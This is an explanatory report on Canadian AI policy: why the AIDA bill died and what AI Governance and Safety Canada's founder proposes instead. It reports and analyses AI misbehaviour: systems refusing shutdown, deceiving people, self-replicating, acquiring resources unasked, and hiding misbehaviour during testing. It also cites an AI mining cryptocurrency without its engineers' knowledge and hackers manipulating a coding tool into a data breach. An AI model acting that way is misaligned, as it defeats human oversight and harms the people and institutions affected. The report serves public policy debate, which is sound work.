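# Wyatt Tessari L'Allié on the death of Canada's AI and Data Act and what should follow it

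## How Canada's AI bill died and how Tessari L'Allié responded

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Canada's first proposed law on artificial intelligence. The federal government introduced it in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten private-sector privacy law. The bill died on 6 January 2025. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié was among those who had tried to strengthen AIDA. He is the founder and director of AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a small non-profit that advises the federal government on advanced AI. Since the bill died, he has pressed Parliament and Mark Carney's government to prepare for AI that outperforms people, which he regards as the biggest threat to Canadians' safety.

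Tessari L'Allié is a former engineer, filmmaker and climate advocate, according to a conference biography, FWD50's *Wyatt Tessari L'Allié*. In January 2026 he told the House ethics committee that he was "more of a generalist" who refers to experts in the field, as recorded in House of Commons of Canada's *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2026). He meant experts at the frontier laboratories, the companies building the most capable systems, and he said they admit that they do not know how to control what they are building. His warnings about the technology are therefore about as reliable as theirs. He has first-hand knowledge of how Ottawa handles the subject, though he is hardly neutral.

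AIGS grew out of a few local meetups in 2022 and incorporated in April 2023. Tessari L'Allié recounts in *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada* (2026) that a one-year grant from an American fund paid for the early community-building, but that American charities could not pay for political work and their money would have looked like foreign interference. Individual Canadian donors fund the group instead. It took in about $80,000 in 2025, twice as much as the year before. More than 700 people have signed up to volunteer, and Tessari L'Allié is the only full-time staff member.

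AIGS Canada's *Volunteering* gives the group's main concern as "upcoming smarter-than-human AI systems". The group uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the first AI systems that match or outcompete people in the real world. AIDA's drafters had not written the bill with such systems in mind, and AIGS set out to have them included. AIGS Canada's *Our Work* lists a written brief on the bill, a second submission on the minister's November 2023 amendments, and Tessari L'Allié's oral testimony to the committee studying the bill.

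### From first reading to prorogation

AIDA would have placed duties on companies that develop, provide or operate "high-impact" AI systems. According to *The Death of Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act* (Attard-Frost, 2025), these companies would have had to assess and reduce risks, keep records and disclose key information about their systems, with monetary penalties and criminal offences for non-compliance. A new AI and Data Commissioner would have enforced the rules. The bill left much of the substance to later regulations.

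The bill moved slowly. Parliament of Canada's *C-27, 44th Parliament, 1st session* dates its introduction to 16 June 2022 and the House's approval in principle, at second reading, to 24 April 2023. The House industry committee held its first meeting on the bill five months later. There, the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, announced that the government would amend its own bill, but he did not provide the text. Geist (2023), in *Why Industry Minister Champagne Broke the Bill C-27 Hearings*, argued that the minister had damaged the hearings in only twelve minutes. Two days after the meeting, the committee voted to compel him to produce the text. The AIDA amendments arrived on 28 November, two months into the hearings, according to the law firm Gowling WLG's chronology in Mondaq's *Bill C-27 timeline of developments*.

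Clause-by-clause study, in which a committee works through a bill in order and votes on amendments, began on 8 April 2024 but soon stalled over a dispute unrelated to AI. The government wanted a new tribunal to hear appeals from the Privacy Commissioner's decisions and impose penalties. The Conservatives wanted to give the tribunal's powers to the Commissioner. By November 2024 the committee had considered eleven amendments.

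The committee moved slowly. At its last meeting on the bill, on 26 September 2024, members were still on clause 2, in the privacy part, according to the transcript in House of Commons of Canada's *INDU Committee Meeting* (2024). They first debated a motion for documents about a federal clean-technology fund, returned to the tribunal for a few minutes, then turned to a motion on electric-vehicle subsidies. Within half an hour of the start, the chair let the officials who had come to answer questions about Bill C-27 go home. The committee never reached AIDA, the third part of the bill. In November it postponed further study until at least February 2025.

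The bill died before February. On 6 January Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the Governor General, on his advice, prorogued Parliament until 24 March. Prorogation ends a parliamentary session and every government bill that has not become law. According to the House of Commons procedural manual *The Parliamentary Cycle*, such bills are "entirely terminated", but in the next session the House can restore a bill to the stage it had reached, either by unanimous consent or by adopting a motion after notice and debate.

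So AIDA was not quite beyond recovery in January, at least on paper. Lawyers writing in Fasken's *Prorogation's Digital Impact* (2025) called the chance of reinstatement "remote", and The Peak, a business newsletter, explained the practical obstacle: opposition leaders had promised to bring the government down as soon as Parliament returned. They never had to. Carney, the new Liberal leader and prime minister, called an election on 23 March, the day before the new session was due to open, so no sitting took place at which anyone could have moved the motion. Dissolving Parliament for an election ends all business before the House. From then on, as Baker McKenzie's *An Election Is Looming* (2025) noted, an AI law would need a fresh introduction or a rewrite by whoever won. (The Carney government later decided against reviving AIDA.)

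### What Tessari L'Allié made of it

No statement by Tessari L'Allié from the days just after prorogation has been found, and the earliest signs of a reaction date from the end of the month. Ottawa Future Thinkers' *Coalition for Responsible AI*, an invitation to a 28 January launch event listing him as host, described Canada's leaders as "asleep at the wheel". AIGS Canada's press release *AIGS launches new Coalition for Responsible AI* (2025), issued two days after the event, gave a fuller account of what had gone wrong.

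AIGS wrote there that the bill "was repeatedly delayed and died on the order paper" despite testimony from Tessari L'Allié and many others, and that elected officials of all parties had given AI too little priority. It said that in the last session MPs had asked 14 questions about AI during Question Period, the daily slot for questioning ministers, compared with 141 about supply management, the quota system that protects Canadian dairy, poultry and egg farmers. It also said that more than 95% of the $2.4 billion for AI announced in the 2024 federal budget went to speeding up AI development, leaving under 5% for affected workers and safety research.

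The count of questions is the better evidence. Fourteen is a tiny number for a session that ran from November 2021 to January 2025, which included the arrival of ChatGPT and the whole life of the bill. Opposition MPs ask most of the questions, so the figure reflects on them at least as much as on the government, which fits the charge against all parties. However, AIGS did not explain how it counted the questions, and the comparison with supply management favours the argument because a well-organised farm lobby keeps that issue in front of MPs.

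The budget figures support a narrower claim, that the government treated AI as an industry to build when it committed $2.4 billion to it. Tessari L'Allié made this point himself in a magazine interview on 3 February, *AI @ A Crossroads* (Nichol, 2025). He said Ottawa still saw AI as a "shiny new tool to grow the economy with" and was missing the social and political upheaval it would bring. By his numbers, about $2.3 billion went to infrastructure and adoption, leaving roughly $100 million for everything he was worried about. Neither the figures nor his remarks show why the bill stalled in committee.

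Tessari L'Allié told Nichol that MPs from every party had asked thoughtful questions after his testimony, but did not prioritise the bill because they could see that voters "hadn't made much noise about AI". AIGS cited a poll in its own release in which 68% of Canadians feared that AI would endanger humans in the long term. Both claims can be true, since people can tell a pollster that something frightens them and never raise it with their MP.

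He concluded that policy advice would not be enough and that someone had to organise the public. To do this, he set up the Coalition for Responsible AI, a citizens' campaign led by AIGS with himself as spokesperson. In the interview he presented it as a response to the bill's failure, but in his later history of AIGS he dates the rethink to September 2024, when the bill was stalled but still before Parliament. Polls pointed to a Conservative win in an election expected in the fall of 2025, and he judged that neither Trudeau nor the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, would act on arguments alone. The campaign was already planned when prorogation gave it a grievance to cite at its launch.

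Nichol also asked which policies should come first. Tessari L'Allié named five kinds of action:

1. Give government the resources to monitor AI and respond to it, including a dedicated Ministry of AI with a seat at Cabinet.
2. Pass a bill that bans dangerous forms of AI and rewards safe deployment and use of the rest, while making sure every Canadian has support through the disruption to jobs and communities.
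3. Champion global talks, with Canada as convenor, because not even the United States or China can control the situation alone.
4. Invest in research on AI governance and safety, since the tools and policies for keeping AI safe do not yet exist.
5. Hold a national conversation on AI, so that people have a say in the future they want with it.

A new law is one of the five items on the list, but he did not ask for AIDA back. His amendments to AIDA show in much more detail what he thinks a law should ban. He also did not ask for a pause in AI development. He would have liked a few more years to prepare, but a pause would need global enforcement and he had seen no workable proposal for one. He considered the matter urgent because he forecast that systems able to outperform people at "just about everything" could arrive within one to three years, a range that ends in early 2028. He therefore thought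 the 2025 election was probably the last before smarter-than-human AI, and that the Coalition's job was to make AI an issue in it.

In *The remarkable story of AIGS Canada*, Tessari L'Allié writes that the Coalition "failed at its goal of getting public attention". The early election cut the preparation time from ten months to three, Donald Trump's return to the White House crowded out other subjects, and a communications contractor did poorly, especially in the English-language media. He also blames himself for being stretched too thin as the only full-time employee. AIGS later put the Coalition on pause, and in 2026 a volunteer was preparing to relaunch it. His theory that the bill died because voters were silent, and that speaking up would have led to action, has therefore never been properly tested.

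### Other explanations for the bill's failure

Many people close to the bill blamed the committee. Constantine Karbaliotis, a privacy lawyer, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that delay in committee to avoid giving the government a "win" contributed far more to the bill's failure than Trudeau's resignation did. Champagne likewise told reporters in September 2024 that the opposition had spent more than a year doing everything possible to slow the bill. Members objected to his remarks at the committee's last meeting on the bill, and the Liberal chair agreed to write to the minister asking him to be more careful in public. openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #136 for Industry, Science and Technology* also records Brian Masse of the New Democrats saying that the government's own side had been delaying, and the Liberal Ryan Turnbull denying that anyone had filibustered.

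The opposition parties had real power over the timetable because they could outvote the Liberals on the committee, as they did that morning, six to five, to pass the motion on the clean-technology fund. But the government caused the months of delay before September 2023 and the two-month wait for the text of the AIDA amendments. Senator Colin Deacon, who sponsored the bill in the Senate, divided the blame similarly in The Hill Times' *Canada remains at the 'wrong end of the data vacuum'*, complaining of the government's "political indifference" and a year of "bickering and gamesmanship" in committee. This is consistent with Tessari L'Allié's account, which partly explains it, since parties risk little by holding up a bill when they expect no voter to punish them for it.

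Poor consultation is harder to reconcile with what he said. The government held no public consultation before it introduced AIDA, and Attard-Frost argues that it developed the act mostly in private with selected industry representatives. The committee received 113 briefs, many of which opposed the bill as written. The Canadian Labour Congress wanted the act reconceived around human, labour and privacy rights, and the Assembly of First Nations warned that a lawsuit was likely because the government had not consulted First Nations. The International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group wanted AIDA withdrawn and reworked as a separate bill. More public pressure of this kind might have killed AIDA sooner.

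His account is still partly right. Attard-Frost also lists a lack of political will among the causes, and the national conversation on Tessari L'Allié's list would address some of the complaint about consultation. But the account is wrong to suggest that AIDA lacked only attention, because a government that cared more about the bill would still have had to win over critics who thought the text was bad.

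The last explanation, and the most important for AIDA in particular, is that the bill bundled AI with privacy reform. In June 2023 the Conservatives moved to split Bill C-27 into three, which the Liberals called a filibuster tactic, according to openparliament.ca's summary of the debate. That September, more than 40 civil liberties groups, experts and academics objected to "shoehorning" AI into the bill. Later talk of separating the two subjects reached no consensus before prorogation, according to Gowling WLG's *Federal privacy reform*, so AIDA had to wait behind a dispute over a privacy tribunal.

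Tessari L'Allié did not mention bundling in either of his early statements. Bundling fits his diagnosis, since parties that badly wanted an AI law could have agreed to separate it from the rest of the bill. But it is a distinct cause, because even MPs who cared a great deal about AI would have had to deal with the tribunal first. Separation might not have saved AIDA. Deacon was sure that privacy reform could have passed with more goodwill, but he was much less sure about AIDA, which he called the most challenging part. Masse told the committee in September 2024 that there was probably no time left to get the AI part through the Senate, even if Parliament ran its full term. If he was right, public pressure would have had to come well before the Coalition existed.

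## What he wants an AI law to ban, whom it should bind and who should enforce it

Tessari L'Allié developed most of his ideas for an AI law as amendments to AIDA, while the bill was still before Parliament. AI Governance & Safety Canada (2023) sent the House industry committee a first brief on 3 November 2023, before the government had released its own amendments. He testified on 29 January 2024 and sent a second brief on 1 March. He did not write these proposals for the Carney government, but he still stands by some of them. When an MP asked him on 26 January 2026 which capabilities to prohibit, he referred her to the AIDA recommendations for details (House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics, *Evidence*, 2026).

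The first brief called for a thorough rewrite. AI Governance & Safety Canada (AIGS) said that with more time it would have recommended taking AIDA out of Bill C-27 and reintroducing it after long consultation, but it thought Canadians could not wait. So more than a year before the bill died, he had seen the case for separating AIDA from the rest of it, but decided to work with the bill as it was. In the second brief, *Feedback on the Minister’s amendments and updated recommendations* (2024), AIGS called the Minister's amendments "commendable" and cut its own requests to five.

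### Banning capabilities as well as uses

The first brief sorted AI into four groups. The highest-risk group was "unacceptable-risk" systems, whose dangers nobody yet knows how to reduce reliably. AIGS wanted a moratorium on possessing these systems or trying to possess them. A new regulator could lift it for a particular system if it was proven beyond reasonable doubt that the system was safe and in the public interest. High-risk general-purpose systems, such as chatbots that can write malicious software, would need licences, audits and incident reports. AIDA's existing duties would apply to high-risk single-purpose tools, such as hiring algorithms, and all other AI would be exempt.

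What puts a system in the top group is mainly what it can do. In January 2026 Tessari L'Allié named five such capabilities, which the first brief defines roughly as follows:

- Refusing shutdown: the system recognises its situation and blocks attempts by users or police to stop it.
- Active deception: in pursuing a goal, the system lies to people or manipulates them into acting against their own interests or society's. A false answer given by mistake does not count.
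- Unprompted self-modification: a system with a task, such as finding a cure for a disease, changes itself to gain new abilities that help with the task.
- Self-replication: in pursuing an unrelated goal, the system copies itself to computers outside its owner's control.
- Commandeering resources: the system acquires or controls money or computing power without explicit instructions from its user or owner.

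The brief also listed the ability to design weapons of mass destruction and the ability to direct lethal weapons outside the defence minister's control. In his January 2024 testimony, which appears in full in AIGS Canada's *“Canada’s on us” L’Allié delivers moving oral testimony on Bill C-27*, Tessari L'Allié warned that the wrong people could use a smarter-than-human system to build such weapons, and that a badly designed system could come to treat people as a threat and outcompete them.

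The Minister's amendments defined a high-impact system by its intended use, and a schedule listed seven kinds: employment decisions, access to services, biometrics, ranking or moderating online content, health care and emergency services, court decisions, and policing. AIGS liked that the government could update the schedule by regulation, and conceded that this was better than its own fixed categories. But a model that rewrites itself is dangerous whether it is screening job applicants or has no use yet, so in March 2024 AIGS asked for the schedule to include capabilities.

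This was a real gap. The amendments put duties on general-purpose systems whatever their use, but these were to assess and reduce risks, and most applied only from release. AIGS's March request would not have closed the gap completely, because adding a capability to the high-impact schedule would have imposed duties but not, on its own, a ban.

A ban on a capability is also harder to enforce than a ban on a use. An inspector can see that a company sells a hiring tool, but has to test a model to learn what it could do. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told the ethics committee in January 2026 that AI systems are learning to hide misbehaviour during testing. Most chatbots can produce a lie in pursuit of a goal, so a ban on systems "capable" of active deception, if read literally, might cover nearly all of them.

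As a backstop, the first brief proposed treating any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, roughly the scale of OpenAI's GPT-4, as unacceptable until proven safe, because nobody can reliably predict what larger models will do. Leading developers passed that threshold long ago, so under this rule it would now be illegal to possess a frontier model in Canada without the regulator's clearance. The five priorities of March 2024 do not include the rule.

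Most of Tessari L'Allié's list does not match the EU AI Act, although he introduced it in January 2026 with the words "To mirror the EU AI Act". Article 5 of the Act prohibits practices including social scoring, exploiting people's vulnerabilities and most live facial recognition by police in public places. The closest match is deception, since the Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that do significant harm. The Act does not ban self-replication, which its preamble mentions only as a possible risk from powerful general-purpose models, and Article 5 does not cover refusing shutdown, self-modification or commandeering resources. He does share the Act's idea of risk tiers with an "unacceptable" one at the top.

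In 2023, AIGS treated the EU's prohibited uses as distinct from its own list, offering them as an optional addition. Other Canadian groups wanted the EU's approach. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, published recommendations that included an outright ban on uses such as facial recognition in public places.

Tessari L'Allié told MPs in January 2026 that such behaviours, including models stealing resources to complete a task, were starting to appear in test settings. He did not cite particular tests.

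### Whom the law should bind

The amendments limited AIDA's main duties to systems and models that companies offer or operate in international or interprovincial trade. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023), the industry department, said that companies would not have to demonstrate compliance during research and development, which matched the EU's approach. AIGS called this a weakness of the EU law that Canada should not copy. Dangerous capabilities can emerge during training, long before release, and a trained model is easy to steal or share. Limiting the duties to trade also leaves out open-source models that people give away, which AIGS feared might one day help someone build weapons of mass destruction.

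The trade limit had a constitutional purpose, because Parliament has power over international and interprovincial trade. To go further, AIGS relied on federal authority over new problems that only national action can solve. That authority plausibly covers a model that could cause a catastrophe, but AIGS wanted the act to cover all AI systems and models, and it is harder to see why a hiring tool used within one province would qualify.

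AIGS admitted that open-source development is hard to regulate, and in March 2024 it proposed simply banning "the worst offences". Its much stricter first brief would have made it a crime to distribute a high-risk general-purpose model, including an open one, in breach of the licensing rules. The high-risk category started at about the size of the model behind the original ChatGPT.

AIDA also exempted federal institutions, along with products and activities under the direction of the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies (section 3 of the combined text in *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27*, Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023). AIGS wanted these exemptions removed so that the moratorium would bind the government and its contractors. The industry department replied to such calls that government institutions already have stricter human-rights obligations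 and a federal directive on automated decisions, and that AIDA would still cover commercial systems sold to police or courts. This is a reasonable answer on discrimination, but it does little about a military model that resists shutdown. AIGS would still have left autonomous weapons under the defence minister's control to treaties and other laws.

AIGS also wanted the law to cover political parties, which could use AI to hold millions of personalised phone conversations with voters who do not realise they are talking to a machine. The bill did not exempt parties by name, but AIGS thought the trade test would leave them out.

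AIGS also wanted the law to reach hardware suppliers. The amendments assigned duties to model developers and to those who make systems available or operate them. AIGS wanted to put this list in a schedule so that regulators could add others, such as chip makers and data-centre owners. Under its first brief, these suppliers would have had to check who their customers were and report their computing capacity. Large training runs need a great deal of computing power, so the government could use this information to find a dangerous project in time to stop it.

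The amendments required companies to keep a written accountability framework describing staff roles and risk management, but the framework did not have to name anyone as legally liable. In March 2024 AIGS proposed borrowing a rule from Quebec's privacy law, which makes the person with the highest authority in an organisation responsible unless they delegate the role. In January 2026 Tessari L'Allié discussed which company should answer for harm. He said that developers such as Google and Meta should be responsible for their models "even after deployment", because the developers understand them best.

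Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models for businesses, had asked for nearly the opposite. It argued in its *Submission to the Committee for Study of AIDA* (2024) that the businesses deploying a model should assess and reduce the risks and label AI output, while the developer gave them "appropriate support". Cohere reasoned that a developer cannot foresee every use and that customers often retrain models for their own purposes. It also cited research on bias suggesting that fixes to a model do not reliably carry over to the products built on it. The Canadian Chamber of Commerce (2024) similarly argued that when a firm adds a chatbot to its customer service, the developer may have no idea how the firm is using it.

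This is persuasive for a hiring tool, where much of the risk depends on how the employer uses it, but much less so for the capabilities on AIGS's list. A model that can copy itself may well have that ability before any customer uses it, and the developer is in the best position to find out.

Both organisations also wanted the amendments to cover less. Cohere wanted to limit high-impact systems to those posing a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and to require outside assessments only for general-purpose systems that met the same test. It said these assessments are expensive and few people are qualified to do them. The Chamber wanted to confine any special duties on general-purpose systems to the riskiest uses, and to drop content moderation from the schedule. It would have limited criminal liability to intentional and egregious uses of AI that cause physical harm or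 serious fraud, whereas AIGS would have made possession of some systems punishable by prison. Cohere and many of the Chamber's members had a direct interest in lighter rules, but their argument about deployers may still be right.

### Who should enforce it

The amendments gave the AI and Data Commissioner power to audit companies, enter their premises and test their systems. The industry minister would keep the power to order a company to stop offering or running a system. The minister could do so when a high-impact or general-purpose system posed a risk of imminent and serious harm, or when an audited company had no way to comply. The Federal Court could then enforce the order. AIGS called these cease-operations orders essential and probably far more effective than fines. It had argued in its first brief that fines would not deter bad actors in an industry with billions of dollars at stake.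 The maximum fine for a company that breached AIDA's main duties was $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever was greater.

AIGS was less happy about who would be in charge. The Commissioner would be chosen by the minister and would be an official in the industry department, which also had a mandate to promote innovation. Cabinet would have to approve any important regulation, which AIGS thought would be slow and bring politics into technical decisions.

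In November 2023 AIGS proposed a commission modelled on the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, which regulates nuclear power. It would have at least 50 staff and would issue licences, make regulations and investigate incidents. Cabinet would appoint its leaders for their expertise, and they would include representatives of bodies such as Public Safety Canada and the Privacy Commissioner's office. AIGS would still have housed the commission in the industry department. It acknowledged the conflict of interest but thought that no other department had such close ties to the technology sector, and that a body attached to Parliament would struggle to coordinate with the rest of government.

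By March 2024 AIGS was willing, as a compromise, to let the Commissioner make the regulations if either a separate office in Parliament monitored how the law was run or AI had its own minister. The Chamber, the main business lobby, agreed with AIGS that the Commissioner should be independent of the industry department. But it wanted narrower audit powers and objected strongly to letting the Commissioner access company systems remotely.

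In January 2026 Tessari L'Allié suggested going much further, with a "very general" statute under which a regulator could bring in new rules "practically overnight". He compared this to Google, which he said has to update its search rules almost daily because websites keep trying to reach the top of the results. He added that parts of the EU AI Act were out of date only two years after it passed. But he did not believe any government had such a system, and admitted, "I can't say in advance if it will work or not". He also did not claim to have the expertise to design one.

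Critics had already objected that AIDA left too much to regulation. Sookman (2023), in *Analyzing AIDA 2.0*, complained that regulations would set all the key obligations, with no principles from Parliament to guide them. The Chamber wanted the important details in the bill itself so that businesses would know what the law required of them. A law that officials could change overnight would worsen both the lack of guidance from Parliament and the uncertainty for businesses.

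AIGS had offered a partial answer in its first brief. Parliament would write baseline definitions into the act, and regulators could add criteria to them later. The definitions had to be clear enough that nobody could pressure regulators into making them meaningless. AIGS conceded that allowing regulators to create new categories could lead to abuse and uncertainty. In January 2026 Tessari L'Allié said that the regulator would need a lot of power, and that a third party would have to make sure the regulator did not abuse it.

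The earlier answer is better. With baseline definitions, MPs would vote on the main bans, the vote Sookman found missing. An overseer can catch misuse of a power but cannot return the decision to Parliament. Rules made overnight also fit badly with prison sentences, because people need to know what is a crime before they act. Fast orders against a particular company are easier to justify, and AIDA already exempted the minister's emergency stop orders from some of the usual steps for making regulations.

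### A worked example: a model that copies itself

Suppose a Canadian laboratory is training a large general-purpose model that it has not released. During an internal test, the model copies itself to another company's servers without being told to. No one has been harmed yet.

Under the Minister's amendments, probably nothing would happen. The main duties would not apply, because the laboratory has not offered the model to anyone or used it in trade. These include the duty to shut down a system and report to the Commissioner after serious harm or a failure of safeguards. The Commissioner could audit the laboratory only with reasonable grounds to believe that it had broken the rules or was likely to, and so far no rule applies to it. The Minister's power to order a halt is also limited to trade. The criminal offence would not apply either, because it requires that someone make a system available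 and that its use cause serious harm or substantial property damage.

If the laboratory was already using the model in its business, for example to write code for its products, the government could argue that this counted as use in trade and that AIDA therefore applied. Otherwise AIDA would begin to apply when the laboratory prepared to release the model. The laboratory would then have to assess the foreseeable harms, test its safeguards and get an outside assessment. Cohere's and the Chamber's changes would have narrowed those duties without affecting the gap before them.

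Under AIGS's first brief, by contrast, the laboratory would need a licence and would have to watch for dangerous capabilities during training. Because the model copied itself to servers outside its owner's control, it would fall under the moratorium. The laboratory would have to report the incident, the commission could order the laboratory to stop, and those who possessed the model could face prison even though the model had harmed nobody. A model that copied itself only between the laboratory's own servers would not meet the brief's definition of self-replication.

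The outcome under the March 2024 version is less certain. If AIGS had also won its argument about research, the model would count as high-impact, the Commissioner could write rules for it, and the head of the laboratory would be liable for breaking them. Whether anyone could go to prison would depend on how Parliament rewrote the criminal offences.

The first brief deals with the incident far better than the amendments do, but it gives the laboratory a reason to hide it, because reporting it would mean admitting to possessing a banned system. Neither brief describes protection for a developer that finds such behaviour, stops it and reports it promptly. A workable law would need that protection, because the regulator would often have no other way to find out. Even with a prompt report, a Canadian order could not shut down copies on servers abroad.

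## Why he now puts a global agreement ahead of a new Canadian law

In February 2025 Tessari L'Allié listed a bill banning dangerous AI second among his five actions, just ahead of global talks. That October AIGS published a six-page white paper, a plan for federal leaders that no longer listed a bill as a separate item. Describing the paper to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics in January 2026, he said, "We don't openly call for much new regulation."

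His position has changed less than it seems. *Governing AI*, AI Governance Tracker's summary of AIGS's 2024 white paper, shows that AIGS already thought domestic rules would push AI development to other countries unless governments coordinated. It still wanted AIDA improved and passed, because there was no time to drop the bill and reintroduce it later. After January 2025, any new law would have to start again as a new bill.

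### From short timelines to a global deal

Tessari L'Allié's argument begins with how soon AGI could arrive. In *Preparing for the AI Crisis* (2025), he wrote that leading laboratories could build it in as little as one to three years. His table of likely impacts lists AGI in 2027 and superintelligence, meaning systems vastly smarter than people, in 2029, with a question mark after each date. He accepted that experts disagree widely and that nobody knows how many technical breakthroughs remain. In January he told MPs that Canada might be lucky and have 10 to 20 years, but that a responsible government had to prepare for the closest scenarios because it would get no second chance.

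Laws are poorly suited to such a short period. He compared current AI to a bear cub, whose scratches and bites people need protection from. If Parliament takes five years to pass that protection, the cub will have become a full-grown grizzly. He said a good rule for today's AI might be out of date by next month.

A Canadian law is also limited because the companies closest to AGI are mostly abroad, and a system that escaped its developers' control anywhere could harm Canadians. A country that paused alone would, in his words, be "at the mercy of those who don't". He concluded that every responsible path requires a global deal, by which he meant anything from a statement of shared principles to enforced limits on development.

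He did not fully establish that conclusion. The strategies he listed included national regulation of each country's own laboratories and a "first mover" plan, in which the first laboratory to build AGI safely would use it to police all the others. That plan might be a terrible idea, but it does not obviously need a treaty. David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who used to lead a safety-testing team at the AI company Anthropic, told MPs in March 2026 that all the important AGI laboratories were basically in the United States. If so, American law could provide much of the control a treaty would for a while, though Duvenaud saw little interest there in using it.

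Speed is also an argument against treaties. Tessari L'Allié told MPs that global solutions "take forever to put in place", citing the decades governments took to agree on the environment. He wants to draft proposals and build alliances now, so that a text is ready to sign when a crisis changes minds. But a government could prepare a bill the same way, and AIGS's briefs on AIDA already contain some of the wording. The better reason to prefer a treaty is its reach, since no Canadian statute can stop a training run in California or China.

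### The October 2025 plan

Tessari L'Allié asked the federal government to focus on four actions by the third quarter of 2026:

1. Pivot to meet the AI crisis. The prime minister would chair a permanent task force on AGI involving key ministers, opposition leaders and premiers, and the government would reassess the priority of other work that AGI was likely to disrupt.
2. Spearhead the global response. Canada would start talks on AGI, host a summit by early 2026 and pay for research on how to govern the technology.
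3. Build Canada's resilience. This covered computing capacity on Canadian soil, preparation for lost income-tax revenue, and stronger defences for critical infrastructure. It also included mandatory AI labelling and a ban on unacceptable capabilities.
4. Hold a national conversation, with public consultations across the country whose results would inform policy at home and abroad.

The plan's summary mentions new regulation only in half a line under the third action. Tessari L'Allié argued that domestic measures could reduce secondary damage, such as cyberattacks and job losses, and let Canada "negotiate from a position of strength", but could not protect Canadians from AGI itself.

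He warned that governments might have less than 18 months, a period ending in April 2027, to put global solutions in place. In its press release, AIGS Canada (2025) instead described the 18 months as the time that might remain before laboratories develop smarter-than-human AI. On the longer of his timelines, AGI would not arrive until late 2028. The 18-month figure is therefore close to a worst case, and he offered no calculation for it.

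In March 2026 he told MPs that AI able to do every economic task a person can do was probably "another six, 12, 18 months" away. The six-month mark passed in September 2026.

### What he would still put into Canadian law

His January testimony added detail to that half-line on regulation. He wanted Parliament to focus on simple measures it could pass quickly, and to give existing regulators the money and power to apply current laws. Human-rights law, for instance, already covers biased algorithms. He also wanted the Privacy Commissioner to have enough resources to keep track of AI.

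He called labelling "a bare minimum". He thought companies would find it a nuisance, so governments would have to force them to do it, preferably through a global standard. He admitted that anyone could defeat a label by photographing the text and copying it elsewhere, but thought a labelling rule would at least give authorities grounds to act against people they caught using unlabelled AI.

He supported changing the Criminal Code and imposing duties on platforms to address deepfakes. He said Canada can hardly stop a teenager in a Russian basement from making a fake image, but it can require Google to take such images down within a set time as a condition of operating in Canada. To protect children, he broadly endorsed the GUARD Act, a US Senate bill that would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and penalise companies whose AI produces sexual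 content for minors.

The Google example weakens his claim that Canada can do little about foreign companies. Companies that want Canadian customers have a reason to obey Canadian rules, so Ottawa could require safety tests before foreign companies sell a model in Canada. But control over market access doesn't give Canada control over what those companies build and keep for themselves.

Unlike the other items on his list, the ban on unacceptable capabilities, such as self-replication, is neither simple nor quick. But he still included it, so he had not given up on domestic law for the largest risks.

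### What MPs asked him

Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked what evidence justified urgent federal action and how to stop fear from driving policy. Tessari L'Allié said that suicides linked to chatbots, record levels of scams and lost entry-level jobs all needed attention, but conceded that they did not in themselves justify a response from the whole of government. He saw them as early signs of where AI was heading. He based his view of that direction on the laboratories' stated goals, their chief executives' forecasts of two to five years, and warnings from engineers who had left. Executives have commercial reasons to talk up their products. The engineers who quit are more credible because they have less to gain, though they too were making predictions.

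By March he could also cite incidents. Hackers had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into breaking into Mexican government systems and stealing data on more than 100 million people. At the Chinese company Alibaba, he said, an AI system given an unrelated task had devised a hack to mine cryptocurrency without its engineers' knowledge. The Mexican case shows how much damage people can do with AI. The Alibaba case is closer to what he fears, because nobody had asked for the behaviour. But the engineers did find out, and neither case involved a system that people could not stop.

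Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois asked whether defending against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy. "Absolutely," Tessari L'Allié replied. He said better cyberdefences would help in the short term, but Canada could not defend itself on its own against an AI able to thwart all its plans. In the long term, only an international solution could prevent such systems from being created, "at least until we're able to control them".

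Thériault then asked why governments should not simply negotiate a global ban. Tessari L'Allié agreed that a global agreement could become a ban, or at least provide a break. He said that if companies in downtown Montreal were developing a nuclear technology that endangered everyone around them, nobody would discuss how to balance safety against other aims, and the government would send in the police. A year earlier he had told Nichol that nobody had produced a workable proposal for a pause. In the white paper he left the question to the proposed talks and warned that a global pause would need cooperation, verification and enforcement "never seen before in human history". By January he supported a halt in principle but did not explain how inspectors would verify one.

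The hardest question was why the great powers would sign. The Liberal Gurbux Saini doubted that the United States, China and Russia cared about anything except remaining superpowers. Tessari L'Allié replied that they are vulnerable too. He said that if anyone creates a superintelligence that people cannot control, everyone loses, so Donald Trump and Xi Jinping will have to work together at some point.

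This works only if leaders believe they would lose control. A government that expects to keep control, and thinks the danger applies mainly to others, has a strong reason to race instead of cooperating. The white paper describes a "potentially decisive first-mover advantage" for whoever builds AGI first and uses it to stop rivals. Etienne Brisson, who runs a support project for people harmed by chatbots, told the same committee that the companies probably think they can control what they are building.

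Tessari L'Allié's plan therefore depends on a crisis. He thought the Trump administration was unlikely to lead talks, but expected the two powers to sign a treaty once they saw no alternative. The crisis would have to be serious enough to change their minds and still leave people in control afterwards. He gave no reason to expect a crisis like that, and his warning that "we may not get a second chance" suggests that a treaty could be too late after the first serious accident.

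Tessari L'Allié expected resistance before a crisis, so Trump's opposition does not refute him. *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Trump vehemently opposed action on AI's risks when the heads of some of the largest AI companies called for it in September 2026. Duvenaud offered a different route to an agreement, in which fear of losing jobs would create public demand for strong laws and Canada would help form a coalition of middle powers large enough that Washington and Beijing would have to include it in negotiations. This route seems more promising, because voters can see job losses well before anyone loses control of an AI system.

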